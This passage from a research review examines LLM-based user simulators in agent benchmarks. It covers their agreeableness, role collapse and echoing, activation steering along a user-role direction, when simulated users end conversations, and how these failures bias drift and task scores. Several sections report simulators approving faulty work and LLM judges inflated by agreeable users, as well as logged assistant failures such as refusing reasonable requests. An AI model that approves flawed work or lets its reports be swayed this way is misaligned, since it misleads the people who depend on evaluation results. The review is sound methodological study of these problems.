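| Coding with an assistant | GPT-5.4-Mini | 20.2% | 65.2% |
| General chat | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.9% | 65.5% |

In retail support alone, the match was 23.3% against a ceiling of 82.2%. The result for GPT-5.4-Mini matters most for current practice, because most other evidence on agreeableness comes from older models. A low match means only that simulators react differently from people. The measure depends heavily on word lists and patterns, and it doesn't count how often a simulator accepts an offer it should refuse.

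*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions to bad service more directly. In the study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a deliberately bad assistant, which was prompted to be unhelpful, tangential and confusing, and whose product search used only part of the information about each item. After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. They reported more frustration with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

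Meshi and colleagues then gave three kinds of simulator, all based on Google's Gemini models, the same experience. One had only a prompt, another was shown three similar real conversations before each message, and a third was trained further on real shoppers' messages. In the decisive test, the examples and the training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, so they didn't show how people react to a bad one.

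Both simulators still adapted much as real shoppers did, becoming more frustrated, asking more clarification questions and accepting fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically, even though its prompt said that it would probably feel more negative if it made no progress and that it could leave at any time. Showing a model how users write, including users with little reason to be annoyed, was evidently more effective than telling it that users get annoyed.

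An LLM judge scored the simulators' frustration, but it agreed only weakly with the shoppers' own reports and tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants. People reading the transcripts did no better at guessing how a shopper had felt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about visible behaviour than about any simulated mood. It also compares whole conversations under good and bad conditions, so it shows whether a simulator responds to its partner but not whether its firmness changes over time.

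### Does firmness wear off?

Among these studies, only Jeong and colleagues tracked simulators message by message, by measuring their activations. Qwen 3.5 9B's activation along the user direction fell over conversations of 20 to 40 messages. It fell with all four prompts, which gave the simulator its goal alone or added demographic details, a description of its writing style, or a full profile. Demographic details produced the highest average activation but also a steeper fall, so giving the model more information about its character did not keep it in the user's role.

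Prompted simulators seem to be agreeable throughout a conversation, but without a direct test, it is only a plausible guess that they become more agreeable as it goes on. The activation was only weakly related to how closely a simulator's style of interaction resembled a real user's. A direct test would make the same unwanted offer at the 4th, 14th and 24th message of otherwise similar conversations and compare how often the simulator accepts.

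### Many real users are cooperative too

Most people may be polite to chatbots, in which case a polite simulator could be a fair model of them. The shopping study gives this some support, since reported frustration stayed low even with an assistant designed to be bad. Real shoppers accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations from that assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant. Real maths students also asked for clarification in more than a third of their messages. The awkward users that Shim and colleagues built are useful for stress tests, but a benchmark made up only of such users would make the public seem more awkward than it is.

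Chopra and colleagues answer part of this objection. They used an automated search to find persona instructions that make simulated conversations resemble real ones. One run began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users but still arrived at personas that caused friction. These personas matched real conversations as well as those from a run that began with terse, sceptical and frustrated users, so the friction was present in the human data. However, the human customers in the support conversations were carrying out the benchmark's own tasks. People with their own money at stake might be more insistent, or give up sooner.

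The objection is strongest when a researcher wants to know how an assistant does with an average user in a conversation that goes well. It is weaker when the assistant performs badly, because real shoppers reacted to the bad assistant and the prompted simulator captured that reaction poorly. It fails when the instructions call for a private, stubborn or angry person, since a cooperative reply is then wrong however common it is among the public. The objection also doesn't justify forgetting. Real customers get confused too, but a benchmark scores the agent against the goal in the simulator's instructions. If the simulated customer asks to return an item it was supposed to exchange, the agent can do exactly what the customer asked and still fail the test.

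## Do simulated users stop at the right time?

A simulated customer that keeps to its goal still has to recognise when it has reached that goal, or when there is no point in going on. Real users usually stop typing and, as Naous and colleagues note, give the assistant no explicit feedback. A simulator can't do that, because the program running the test prompts it for a new message after every reply. Either the simulator must signal that the user has left, or something else must end the conversation.

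### Ways of ending a conversation

The simplest way for a simulator to end a conversation is to write a stop word. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) ends the conversation and scores the agent as soon as the simulated customer writes a fixed marker. A trained simulator can use a special token instead. Naous and colleagues added one to the vocabulary of UserLM-8b and trained the model to produce it after the assistant's last reply in each real conversation.

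Agents that already use tools can end a conversation by calling one. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave both agents in their negotiations a tool for ending the conversation at any point, so the customer doesn't always decide when such a conversation ends.

A separate model can also judge when the dialogue should end. In SPASM, Luo and Laban use one that reads the last few messages, starting after a set number of turns. It can end the dialogue only if the user's latest message clearly closes the conversation, for example with "thanks" or "that's all", and contains no question, and the recent messages raise no new concern. If the user still seems worried or uncertain, the dialogue continues.

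These rules guard against stopping too soon, but they work badly for two kinds of user. Someone who gives up in annoyance is still worried, so the detector may keep the conversation going. An over-agreeable user who says thanks for a useless answer satisfies all the rules. The detector receives only the recent messages, without the user's goal, so it cannot detect that the problem is unsolved.

Most designs add a length cap as a backup. Luo and Laban, for example, stop after 25 turns per speaker. A cap prevents endless conversations, but the cutoff point is unrelated to what the user wanted.

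### Simulators that don't stop

Jeong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to play a struggling maths student who was expected to end the conversation with a closing phrase. The model often repeated itself and failed to produce the phrase, so every conversation ran to the cap of 15 student messages. The researchers then had GPT-5 Mini find the earliest point at which the student had finished the problem, moved on to another one or started going in circles. Cutting the conversations there shortened 434 of 444 and reduced the average to about 6 student messages. By this measure, roughly 60% of the simulator's messages came after the conversation should have ended.

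Naous and colleagues compared the points where each simulator produced its end signal with the points where real users had stopped, using 8,011 real conversations from the PRISM dataset. The F1 score is high only when a large share of the simulator's endings were correct and it caught a large share of the real endings.

| Simulator | Type | F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 1.38 |
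| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | prompted | 3.47 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | prompted | 3.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted | 15.31 |
| USP-8b | trained | 21.31 |
| UserLM-1b | trained | 56.83 |
| UserLM-8b | trained | 63.54 |

The prompted simulators' scores are extremely low. In conversations with four assistant replies, a program that signalled an ending after every reply would score an F1 of 40, because a quarter of its signals would be correct and it would miss no endings. F1 alone doesn't distinguish stopping too late from stopping too early, but Naous and colleagues report that prompted assistants rarely end conversations at all.

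The comparison is a little unfair to the prompted simulators. They were instructed to end the conversation once they believed the user's intent was fulfilled, but their score depended on when a particular person had left. People also leave because they are bored or the assistant has failed. The intent was only a general summary of what the user wanted, which makes it hard to tell when the assistant has done enough. The UserLM models, by contrast, were trained on conversations that each ended with an example of stopping.

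Staying in role and knowing when to stop seem to be separate skills. USP-8b did better than any other simulator on the quiz test but scored only 21 here. Even UserLM-8b made many mistakes. Naous and colleagues do not report how well people can guess when another person would stop, so it is unclear how much better a simulator could do.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that negotiations with echoing lasted slightly longer on average than those without (9.6 turns against 8.7). They conclude that role confusion does not make either agent end the conversation early. The difference is small, and longer conversations could lead to echoing rather than the reverse. The averages also cover only completed deals, so they leave out any customer who walked away.

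### Predicting when a real user leaves

Jeong and colleagues tested whether several newer models could tell when a person would quit. They first sorted public logs of people working with AI systems, including coding agents, by how the conversation ended. One category covered conversations in which the user got what they wanted, and seven covered failures by the assistant, such as forgetting earlier instructions, inventing facts or refusing a reasonable request.

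They then drew 735 dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to cover these categories. Each dialogue had eight exchanges of one user message and one reply. After each exchange, the model read the dialogue so far and predicted whether the user would continue or quit. Its first prediction of a quit counted as its answer. They tested each dialogue twice, swapping the order of the two options.

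| Model | Predicted a quit too early | Predicted the right exchange | Never predicted a quit | Right exchange if quitting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3% | 1.6% | about 83% | 2.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 26.0% | 3.9% | about 70% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 48.4% | 4.4% | about 47% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% | 10.7% | about 30% | 4.9% |

The first two columns of figures come from Jeong and colleagues, and the third is the remainder. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the hit rate of a simulator that quits with the same probability after every exchange, with that probability set to match the model's share of early quits.

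Jeong and colleagues call the first of these figures the disengagement rate and define it as the share of dialogues in which the model quits before the final exchange, while the real user was still there. A perfect simulator would have a disengagement rate of zero and an exact-match rate of 100%, so Gemini 3 Flash's disengagement rate of 59.4% is not in itself more realistic than GPT 5.4's 26.0%. GPT 5.4 usually stays after the real user has gone, while Gemini usually leaves first.

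Only Gemini was clearly better than random quitting at predicting the exchange where the real conversation ended. The other three models matched real endings about as often as expected by chance, given how readily each one quits.

In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, making a simulator quit more often did little to improve when it quit. Strongly steering Qwen's activations along the user direction raised its disengagement rate from 48.4% to 66.8%, but its exact-match rate stayed at 4.4%, and in about 15% of the dialogues it predicted a quit after the first exchange. Gentler steering raised exact matches only to 5.9%. Jeong and colleagues see some increase in quitting as a step towards realism, because simulators that never give up make an agent look better than it is.

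The models also differed in whether the assistant's failures affected their predictions. Qwen quit early in 51.8% of the dialogues that ended in a failure and in 27.0% of those that ended normally. GPT 5.4's rates were 26.5% and 23.0%, so it hardly distinguished a user in difficulty from a satisfied one. Gemini quit early slightly more often in the normal dialogues (64.5% against 58.6%), but only about 100 dialogues ended normally, so that difference could be due to chance.

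The models were asked to predict quitting, which is a different task from playing a user who quits. The prompt gave them no profile of the user, and a model playing a short-tempered customer might behave differently. The sample also contains only people who stayed for eight exchanges, so it can't show how long a simulator would carry on in conversations that real users abandon after two. A simulator that never gives up would inflate the agent's results most in those short conversations.

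### Early endings in agent benchmarks

In a benchmark such as τ-bench, a simulated user who stops too early can hurt the agent's score more than one who stops too late. When the customer, played by GPT-4, writes the stop marker, the benchmark compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome. The agent gets one point if the database matches and its messages contained all the required information, and zero otherwise. Stopping before the work is done can make success impossible, while the database usually stays correct if the customer keeps talking afterward.

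A simulated customer who leaves too early can fail an agent that has made no mistake. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent has to process the return and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. If she says goodbye as soon as the agent confirms the return, before hearing the second figure, the agent fails. She also can't see the agent's tool calls, so if the agent announces a return that it hasn't yet made, she may leave before it happens.

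Yao and colleagues reduced such problems by running each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, checking every task with a low or zero success rate, and rewriting ambiguous instructions. This should reveal instructions that regularly mislead the customer, but it is less likely to reveal a customer who leaves too soon in one run out of twenty.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, reports an error rate of 40% for the simulated customers in its retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In a new set of telephone-support tasks, the rates were 16% and 6%. The simulated user in these tasks has a mock phone with tools for actions such as switching off airplane mode, and the phone's state determines what the user can truthfully report. Barres and colleagues credit the lower rates to these constraints, although the tasks differ in other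 ways too.

For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), another benchmark in the series, two annotators with customer service experience labelled every user message in 194 conversations. They counted an error as critical if it could prevent even a correct agent from succeeding, for instance if the simulated user made up identity details or pursued a different goal. Only 4 conversations, about 2%, contained a critical error.

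These totals cover all kinds of error, so they give only an upper limit on how common harmful early endings were. If the annotators counted such endings as critical errors, the endings affected at most about 12% of the retail conversations, 6% of the telephone-support conversations and 2% of those in *τ-Knowledge*. The failure analysis by Mehri and colleagues comes closer to measuring early endings, but its figure of 21% combines users who left too early with users who never left.

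Early ending is less well documented than failure to end. A program can count the conversations that reach the length limit, but detecting an early ending requires checking the conversation against the user's goal. Some scoring rules also hide early endings. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' medical consultations, a conversation counted as successfully completed when either agent called the tool for ending it, so a simulated patient who left before describing the main symptom would have been recorded as a success.

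## Why do simulated users lose their role?

Role collapse has four main explanations. Luo and Laban hypothesized three of them after finding that clients in their dialogues turned into advisers. The fourth, fading attention, comes from earlier research on chatbots that stop following their instructions in long conversations. The table describes each explanation and what we would expect to see if it were the main cause.

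| Explanation | What goes wrong | When slips should begin | What should prevent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched labels | The history presents the partner's messages as the simulator's own | once there is a history to misread | labels that match the speaker |
| Assistant habit | Post-training taught the model to help, and the role prompt doesn't override this | from the first message | different training |
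| Mutual imitation | Each model copies the other's slips | after one side has slipped, then more and more | a partner that keeps its role |
| Fading attention | The opening instructions lose influence as the text grows | late in the conversation | repeating the instructions |

These causes can operate together, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another. The timing of a slip out of role still helps to tell them apart, because fading attention is unlikely to explain a slip in the second message.

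### Mismatched labels

If a simulator's input labels its partner's offer of help as the simulator's own message, the simulator is likely to offer more help. Luo and Laban argue that this mislabeling happens when both speakers in a simulation receive the same transcript with the same fixed labels, because those labels can't be correct from both points of view.

Their main evidence is that annotators found no echoing once the history labeled every message SELF or PARTNER, even though the personas, the models and the order of speaking stayed the same. None of the other explanations has such direct support from an experiment on simulated users.

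The experiment doesn't show which part of the change mattered. The new labels identified the speaker correctly, but they may also have removed wording that the models associate with assistants. Testing the ordinary chat template with correctly swapped labels would separate these two explanations. The LLM judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations. The annotators rejected all of those cases, so the figure of zero depends on trusting the annotators over the judge.

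Relabelling also didn't remove persona drift. Luo and Laban repeatedly asked the client the same questions and measured how far its answers moved in meaning, with 0 meaning no change. In conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, relabelling reduced the drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. For DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about its motivation, the reduction was only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Something other than the labels must cause part of the drift.

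### The assistant habit

Luo and Laban also suspect assistant bias, noting that few datasets train models to ask for help realistically or to push back. A model playing the client therefore tends to "snap back" to acting like an assistant. The partner's messages may make this worse, since each one adds another example of assistant-like writing to the client's input.

Of the four explanations, only this one can account for faults in an opening message, when there is no history to mislabel, no partner to imitate and hardly any text between the instructions and the reply. For example, Qwen 3.5 9B writes long, formal opening requests, though these show assistant bias, not role collapse.

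#### Evidence from training

If post-training creates the habit, a model without post-training should be easier to turn into a user. Naous and colleagues tested this by training Llama models of two sizes to write real users' messages, starting from both the base model and the assistant version of each. They measured perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The table also gives results on the tests of role, intent and ending described earlier, and an AI-text detector's score for how human the messages looked, with real people's messages scoring 90.

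| Result after user training | Small model, from base | Small model, from assistant | Larger model, from base | Larger model, from assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on real users' messages (lower is better) | 10.33 | 18.45 | 7.42 | 27.25 |
| Looked human to the detector (0 to 100) | 78.96 | 53.79 | 80.21 | 56.54 |
| Ended where real users did (F1) | 56.83 | 45.21 | 63.54 | 56.96 |
| Stayed in the user role | 91.30% | 91.13% | 93.95% | 95.45% |
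| Kept to its request | 93.55% | 98.00% | 94.65% | 97.75% |

Simulators that started as assistants predicted users' messages less well and looked less human than those that started as base models, even after training on about a million samples. The 8-billion-parameter assistant was a worse starting point than the 1-billion-parameter one, although the larger base model was better than the smaller one. Naous and colleagues suspect that assistant models learn largely from synthetic text that is unlike what users write, whereas base models learn mostly from natural text.

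In the last two rows, however, simulators that started as assistants stayed in role about as well as the others and kept to their request slightly better. The habit therefore seems to have a lasting effect on style and on when conversations end, but training can remove most role slips whether or not the simulator started as an assistant. The assistant model Llama3-8b-Instruct stayed in role in 63.25% of quiz conversations when prompted to play a user, compared with 95.45% after user training.

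That improvement supports the assistant-habit explanation, but training may also have removed a mismatch between the simulator's role and its label in the chat template. Naous and colleagues describe one version of their trained simulator that writes its opening message directly after the template's marker for the user's turn, whereas a prompted simulator normally writes after the assistant's marker.

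Before any user training, the two assistant models predicted real users' messages better than the base models did, with perplexities of 20.80 and 36.29 against 53.54 and 40.86. If post-training only pulled models away from users, the base models should have done better. They may have done worse because they have little practice with instructions and chat formats, but whatever the reason, prompting a base model is not enough to make it a good user simulator.

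### A direction for the user's role

Jeong and colleagues looked for the assistant habit inside a model by searching its activations for a direction that leads from the assistant's viewpoint to the user's. A model's activation at a given layer (one of the successive stages of its processing) is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The difference between two activations is then a direction in that space.

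1. They sampled 100,000 dialogues from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and language models. GPT-5 Mini sorted these into 24 types, such as programming or translation, and the researchers drew 30 of each type, 720 in all.
2. Qwen 3.5 9B read each dialogue and wrote a one-paragraph reflection on it from the user's perspective, then another from the assistant's. It did this with three wordings of the instruction, which gave six paragraphs per dialogue.
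3. GPT-5 Mini checked the paragraphs, and the researchers discarded those that failed to represent the assigned perspective.
4. They fed each remaining paragraph back through Qwen and recorded the activation at the paragraph's first token.
5. They subtracted the assistant's activation from the user's for each pair and averaged the differences.

In symbols, the user-role direction at layer ℓ is

v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ_{d ∈ D} [h_ℓ(d, user) − h_ℓ(d, assistant)]

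where D is the set of dialogues, and h_ℓ(d, user) and h_ℓ(d, assistant) are the activations for the two reflections on dialogue d. Because both paragraphs are about the same conversation, its topic and wording should largely cancel out, leaving what differs between the roles. Jeong and colleagues avoided using the raw messages because assistant models default to the assistant's role. To measure how strongly a simulator's message activates the user role, they project its activations onto this direction, which gives a single number per token, and average over the message.

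One dialogue is about congratulating a graduate. Qwen's reflection as the user is about recognising someone's hard work, while its reflection as the assistant explains how it turned general advice into a usable template. Both are polished paragraphs that few people would write about a chat. The direction therefore captures an assistant model's idea of how the two roles differ, which may not match real users.

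#### Opposition to assistant-like traits

If assistant training conflicts with the user role, the conflict should be visible in the model's activations. Jeong and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 20 traits typical of assistants, including being helpful, polite and explanatory. They had Qwen answer the same neutral questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. They then compared each trait's direction with the user-role direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

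Most traits had a negative similarity to the user role, with accommodating, rational and cooperative the most negative, as we would expect from the assistant-habit explanation. The similarities were small, though, so the user role is far from the exact opposite of the assistant. Four traits (explicit, deferential, generic and patient) had a positive similarity. A simulator with a strong user-role activation is therefore not necessarily a stubborn customer.

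Adding the direction to Qwen's activations made opening requests shorter and more casual, and subtracting it made them longer and more formal, which is evidence that it causally affects style. This doesn't show that simulators lose their role in ordinary conversations because this activation is weak. Jeong and colleagues measured the relationship with the 20 traits only in Qwen 3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B, they tested the effects of adding the direction.

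### Mutual imitation

Language models continue patterns in their input. Luo and Laban argue that this makes a conversation between two models a closed loop. Once the client has given advice, that advice is in both models' input, and both may treat it as normal. Each slip then makes the next more likely, until the two speakers sound alike.

Imitation can spread a role slip in either direction, but something else has to produce the first one. In their budget dialogue, the client began to advise while the responder was still in role, and the responder then went along with the advice. In the CAMEL conversations, the assistant started giving instructions first and the simulated user followed it.

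Echoing rates varied with the partner, which gives the explanation some support. As clients, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 each echoed most when talking to a copy of themselves, which might be expected if similar models imitate each other easily. Qwen-Plus did not, and with 50 conversations per pairing the pattern could be partly chance. The results also don't suggest that a model prone to echoing makes every partner echo more. GPT-4o-mini echoed most as a client, but the other two models echoed least when it was the responder.

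Luo and Laban's success with relabelling doesn't settle the matter either, because it supports both explanations. They expect relabelling to weaken imitation as well, since a client that recognises a message as its partner's is less likely to continue it.

### Fading attention

The fading-attention explanation comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind CAMEL, in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round. One copy played the user and the other the agent, each with its own system prompt. For example, one agent had to reply in French, while its partner had to respond with lots of joy.

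The benchmark tested whether the agent still followed its prompt at a given round by replacing the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and generating the agent's reply again. A short program, rather than an LLM judge, scored the reply from 0 to 1. If the prompt told the agent to speak French, for example, the score was the estimated probability that the reply was in French. The benchmark has 100 prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

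In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less and less as the conversations went on. The score of gpt-3.5-turbo-16k declined less, but still fell by about 10%. The agent playing opposite the simulated user also gradually adopted that user's instructions. Forgetting its own prompt would not explain why an agent adopts its partner's, so imitation explains this result at least as well as fading attention does.

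#### Why attention might matter

Before producing each token, a model weighs all the earlier tokens. Each of its many attention heads, the components that do this weighing, spreads a total weight of 1 over them. Li and colleagues tracked the share that falls on the system prompt,

π(t) = Σ_{i ≤ |s|} α_{t,i}

where |s| is the length of the system prompt in tokens and α_{t,i} is the weight on token i when the model has t tokens of input. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would have 10% of it at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 2,000, and the share would fall smoothly with every token. In the head that they plotted, from the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share stayed almost level while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

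Li and colleagues explain the steps with a simplified mathematical model. The agent's own words stay close to the region of activation space that the system prompt occupies, while the partner's words widen that region, so the prompt's share shrinks. The mathematical model leaves out large parts of a real network, and the plot covers only one attention head in 12 conversations. They describe the observation as a co-occurrence and the causal link as a hypothesis.

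Changing a model's attention directly is one way to test whether attention to the system prompt affects how well the model follows its instructions. A method called split-softmax replaces π, the system prompt's share of attention, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weight on everything else to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. In 20 pairings of prompts on LLaMA2-chat-70B, this made the agent follow its instructions more closely. For the same loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test, it worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages.

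Giving the instructions more weight would probably make the model follow them better whatever had caused the drift, so the improvement is only weak evidence that fading attention was the cause. The timing also fits that explanation poorly, because split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later, when a fix for fading attention should have helped most.

The experiment measured the agent, whose instructions were mostly about format, and both models date from 2023. Later studies of simulated users suggest that fading attention explains less of the problem. Relabelling the history removed the echoing that people could see, even though the conversations were no shorter and the instructions were not repeated. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, simulators that received an updated checklist of their goal before every message kept more of their rules but still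 broke many. In both cases, something other than fading attention seems to have caused most of the problem.

### Activation over 40 messages

The clearest sign of change over a long conversation is that user-role activation fell when Qwen 3.5 9B played the user for 20 to 40 messages. Jeong and colleagues sampled 100 recorded dialogues for this test, of which 95 finished and the other 5 ran out of memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played the assistant, using the recorded dialogue as a reference to keep the new conversation on the same course without copying it word for word.

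The activation fell under all four prompts, and the averages differed little between them. They were −1.65 for the goal with demographic details, −1.69 for the goal alone, −1.78 for the full profile and −1.80 for the goal with a description of writing style. In one example, the description specifies numbered lists and a polite, formal tone because the person wrote that way, so a lower activation may be a more faithful imitation.

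Mutual imitation probably isn't needed to explain the fall, since the assistant was following a real conversation and had little chance to copy the simulator's slips. The simulator could still have copied its own earlier messages or the assistant's normal style. Fading attention would also produce a gradual fall, but Jeong and colleagues didn't measure attention.

Part of the decline might be normal. A user's first message makes a request, while later ones often answer questions or confirm details, so a real person's messages might also score lower as the conversation goes on. Projecting the recorded human messages onto the same direction would show whether they do, but Jeong and colleagues don't report this. For now, the decline is a correlation between activation and position in the conversation, observed in a single model with 9 billion parameters.

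### Facts that any explanation has to fit

Some slips come too early for fading attention or mutual imitation to have caused them. In the negotiations run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, when they echoed, began around turn 3 or 4 on average, and prompted simulators answered their own quiz questions in the second message. The more likely causes of these early slips are the model's habit of acting as the assistant, or mismatched labels where the software hasn't corrected them. Slips more commonly begin around turn 8, late enough that the slower causes could have contributed, although that is also about when a sale ends.

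Reasoning before each reply barely reduced echoing in the same negotiations. This is modest evidence against fading attention, because if simulators slipped by overlooking their instructions, reasoning first should have helped. The result fits the other explanations better. A model that has misread who said what will reason from that mistake, and post-training shapes the reasoning as well as the reply.

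The small Llama model in those negotiations echoed less than many larger models. This fits the assistant-habit explanation if weaker assistants have less of a habit to overcome, and Naous and colleagues also found that the larger assistant was harder to turn into a user. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama echoed about as rarely as the small one, and GPT-5, a much stronger assistant, was among the most reliable customers, so the habit evidently doesn't strengthen steadily with ability.

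The post-training that makes a model eager to help may also make it better at keeping to an assigned role. Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B before and after training on human feedback and found that the trained version gave more of its attention to the system prompt, although the share still fell from turn to turn. Depending on their training, models of any size could therefore be better or worse at staying in role. This would explain the results for both the Llama models and GPT-5, but it is a guess, since the negotiation study compared models from different companies and didn't vary the training of any one of them.

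None of the four explanations accounts for the effect of the setting. GPT-4o echoed far more as a car buyer than as a buyer of industrial supplies, even though its post-training and length limit were the same. The language of a car sale may be easier to slip into, or the car buyer's instructions may leave more room for echoing. Testing this would require the same model to play both buyers against a scripted seller, with correct labels and conversations of equal length, so that only the setting differed.

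## How does a drifting simulator distort measurements of the tested model?

Researchers measure drift by scoring the tested model at several points in a long conversation, for example on how well it keeps to an assigned character. A lower score at turn 20 than at turn 1 doesn't by itself show that the tested model has drifted, because its reply at turn 20 depends on every message the simulator has sent as well as on its own tendencies. If the simulator stopped playing a worried patient at turn 8 and started giving advice, the rest of the conversation was not the one the researchers intended to test.

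### Two sources of change

Let Sₜ be the tested model's average score at turn t with the simulator that the researchers used, and Rₜ the average score it would get with a partner that stayed in role. Then

Sₜ − S₁ = (Rₜ − R₁) + Pₜ

The left side is the change researchers observe. The term in brackets is the change under a steady partner, and Pₜ, which can be positive or negative, is the change caused by the simulator's departures from its role. If both partners open with the same message, S₁ and R₁ are equal on average, so Pₜ is Sₜ − Rₜ.

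A single run with one simulator gives only the left side. Measuring the other two terms takes two sets of conversations with the same tested model, personas and opening messages. In one set, researchers verify that the partner stays in role, and in the other, the partner collapses. Even then, Rₜ − R₁ describes the tested model with a particular kind of user, because a consistently hostile customer would probably provoke a different change than a consistently friendly one.

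The tested model can help cause the simulator's collapse, so running one set of conversations and sorting the transcripts by whether the simulator collapsed can give misleading results, even though it would use fewer resources. In Luo and Laban's dialogues, for example, the same client could echo much more often with one partner than with another. The collapsed transcripts may be the ones in which the tested model had already begun to drift, and sorting would then attribute to the simulator a change that the tested model started. Discarding the collapsed transcripts has the same flaw.

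Researchers can avoid this by deciding for themselves which conversations collapse. They can run each conversation twice and instruct the simulator to drop its role in one run. They can also copy a conversation at turn 8, then continue one copy with an in-role message and the other with advice, so that both share the same history.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher runs 100 long conversations and scores the tested model's persona from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model keeps fully to its assigned character. Every conversation starts at 90. By the last turn, 60 conversations are still at 90 and 40 have fallen to 50, so the average is 74 and the observed change is −16.

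The researcher then repeats the 100 conversations with a simulator that stays in role. Only 10 fall to 50, and the average is 86. The average drops 4 points with a steady user, so the first simulator caused the other 12 points of the 16-point drop in the first run. Without the second run, the researcher would report four times as much drift as the model shows with a steady user.

Early endings add a separate error, because a conversation that ends early has no score at the last turn. Suppose that in the first run, the simulator says goodbye early in 20 of the 40 falling conversations. That leaves 60 steady conversations scoring 90 and 20 falling ones scoring 50, for an average of (60 × 90 + 20 × 50) / 80 = 80. The observed change shrinks from −16 to −10, although the tested model is no more stable. The size and direction of the error depend on which conversations end early.

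| Conversations that the simulator ends early | Average of those left | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | −16 |
| 20 that fall | 80 | −10 |
| 20 that stay steady | 70 | −20 |
| 8 that fall and 12 that stay steady | 74 | −16 |

Conversations that end early could bias the measured score in either direction. A simulator might leave when the tested model's score is falling, because the replies have become odd or useless, or when the score is steady, because the simulated user already has what they came for. Endings avoid this bias only if they are unrelated to the score.

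If 20 of 100 scores are missing, the other 80 average 80, and the researcher knows nothing else about the missing ones, the full average could be anywhere from 64 (if all the missing scores were 0) to 84 (if they were all 100). Readers can work out this range only if the researcher publishes the number of conversations behind each average.

In this example the two errors partly cancel. The simulator's collapse lowered the average by 12, from 86 with a steady partner to 74, and its early goodbyes raised it by 6, to 80. The final average can therefore look plausible even when the simulator has failed.

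### Which way each failure pushes the score

Drift studies score character or behaviour, while most agent benchmarks score task completion. The same simulator failure can move the two scores in different directions. The entries on drift below are inferences, because experiments so far have measured task results and ratings.

| Simulator's failure | Effect on a task score | Effect on measured persona drift |
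|---|---|---|
| Turns assistant-like | Up if its help is correct, down if it misleads the tested model | Hides drift if practical advice replaces the messages that provoke it; adds drift if the tested model takes over the user's role |
| Gives way too easily | Up, because faulty work passes | Hides drift that pressure would have provoked; adds drift if both sides keep agreeing and escalate |
| Forgets its goal | Down against the original goal, up if the new goal is easier | Either way, depending on the new subject |
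| Ends too early | Down if work remains | Either way, depending on which conversations end |
| Ends too late | Often no change | Adds turns that a real user would never have reached |

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately caused several of these failures to test them. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things like web apps, games and design assets. For each session, GPT-5.6 Terra played the original user from a written profile, once normally and once with an altered profile, different instructions or a shorter limit on messages. Both replays used the same opening message, files and agent.

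They scored the replays with many measures, including an interaction rating adapted from SimulatorArena and an LLM judge's score for how far the agent fulfilled the user's intent. SimulatorArena is a 2025 benchmark by Dou, Galley and colleagues that checks simulators partly by whether their assessments of an assistant agree with people's. The table gives the altered replay's score minus the normal one's. The columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

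| Change to the simulated user | Interaction rating | Fulfilment of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Approves faulty work | +1.02 | +0.08 |
| Stops at about half the real user's number of messages | +0.28 | −0.06 |
| Helps the agent to debug | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.03 |
| Pursues a different goal | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | −0.67 | −0.05 |

Approving faulty work had by far the largest effect on the conversation's rating, raising it substantially. In the same comparison, a separate rating of the document the agent produced rose by only 0.15, which could be chance.

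The judge's fulfilment score also rose when the user approved everything. The work may have been better, but this judge reads the conversation as well as the files, so a user who keeps saying the work is fine may sway it. An agreeable simulator could then inflate a score that is supposed to be independent of the simulator.

When conversations ended early, the agent finished less of what the user wanted, yet the interaction got a better rating, perhaps because the user had less time to find faults. A researcher who used only one of these measures would misjudge how early endings bias results in general.

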